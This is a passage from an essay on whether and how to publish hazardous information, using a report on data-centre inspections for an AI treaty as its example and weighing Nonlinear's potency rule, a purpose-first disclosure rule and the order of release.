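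These replies give an author some grounds for choosing between similar forms of release, though none of them shows that anyone can know the total effect of a publication. By DiGiovanni's own standard, removing the list of tricks is better than publishing everything if it does better on every reasonable estimate, and it does better in all three columns. He could fairly object that the columns leave out effects nobody has thought of, including any that removing the list might have, but that seems a poor reason to publish the list.

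### Simpler rules

An author who distrusts these numbers can decide without them, using a rule that Nonlinear summarises. The rule starts with the "potency" of the information, meaning how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. If the potency is low, the author can share the information. If it is high, the author asks how many other people already know the information or soon will. If few do or will, it may be worth controlling the information itself. If many do or will, it makes more sense to control how people use it.

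The rule quickly clears the many papers that could hardly matter to anyone. It works less well for important ones, because potency measures the size of an effect, not whether the effect is good. The report most able to help a treaty may also be the most potent. Authors can also easily misjudge how well known something is. Nonlinear's summary gives the example of poisoning Tylenol capsules, which had long been possible but began to happen repeatedly once it was publicised.

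A commenter on biological risks objected to discussing all strategy openly. Before disclosing anything hazardous, the commenter tries to have a clear objective and then looks for the least hazardous way to achieve it, and is wary of vague aims such as "improving background knowledge".

For the inspection report, a clear objective would be to get the officials drafting a treaty to include checks on data centres before negotiations end. Circulating the report to those officials would meet that objective, so under the rule that is the option to choose, and no estimate of how likely cheating is is needed. A private report would not be enough if the objective were to have outside experts test the proposals, or to let each government know that the other had read them. In that case, the rule would support publishing the report without the list of tricks. The list should be published only if some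 objective requires the general public to have it.

Some of the value of publishing comes from readers and uses the author did not foresee, which a purpose defined in advance leaves out. Applied strictly, the rule would keep many harmless papers private because their authors could not say who needed them. It makes more sense to apply it only to the parts of a paper that pose a recognisable hazard. The rule is also easy to evade, since almost any disclosure serves the purpose of "informing the debate". An author can guard against this by writing down who should do what differently after reading the hazardous part, and by when.

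DiGiovanni argues that a rule of thumb does not avoid the problem of cluelessness, since someone still has to explain why following it should lead to better consequences. There is a modest explanation when the choice is between two versions of a report that serve the same purpose. The versions differ mainly in the hazardous material, so most of the effects the author cannot predict are the same for both. The explanation is much weaker for the choice between publishing and not publishing, so there the author has to rely on the full estimate.

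Since publication cannot be undone, the order of release also matters. Suppose the researcher sends the inspection report to officials first. On the original single-number estimates, then publishing it in full would add 2 units of benefit and 3.2 units of harm, so the researcher should not do so. But the officials may reply that every government able to cheat already knows the tricks. In that case, the 1.8 units of harm that come from cheating would disappear, and publishing would add 0.6 units of value. If the tricks surprise the officials, the researcher has a strong reason to leave the list of tricks out of any public version.
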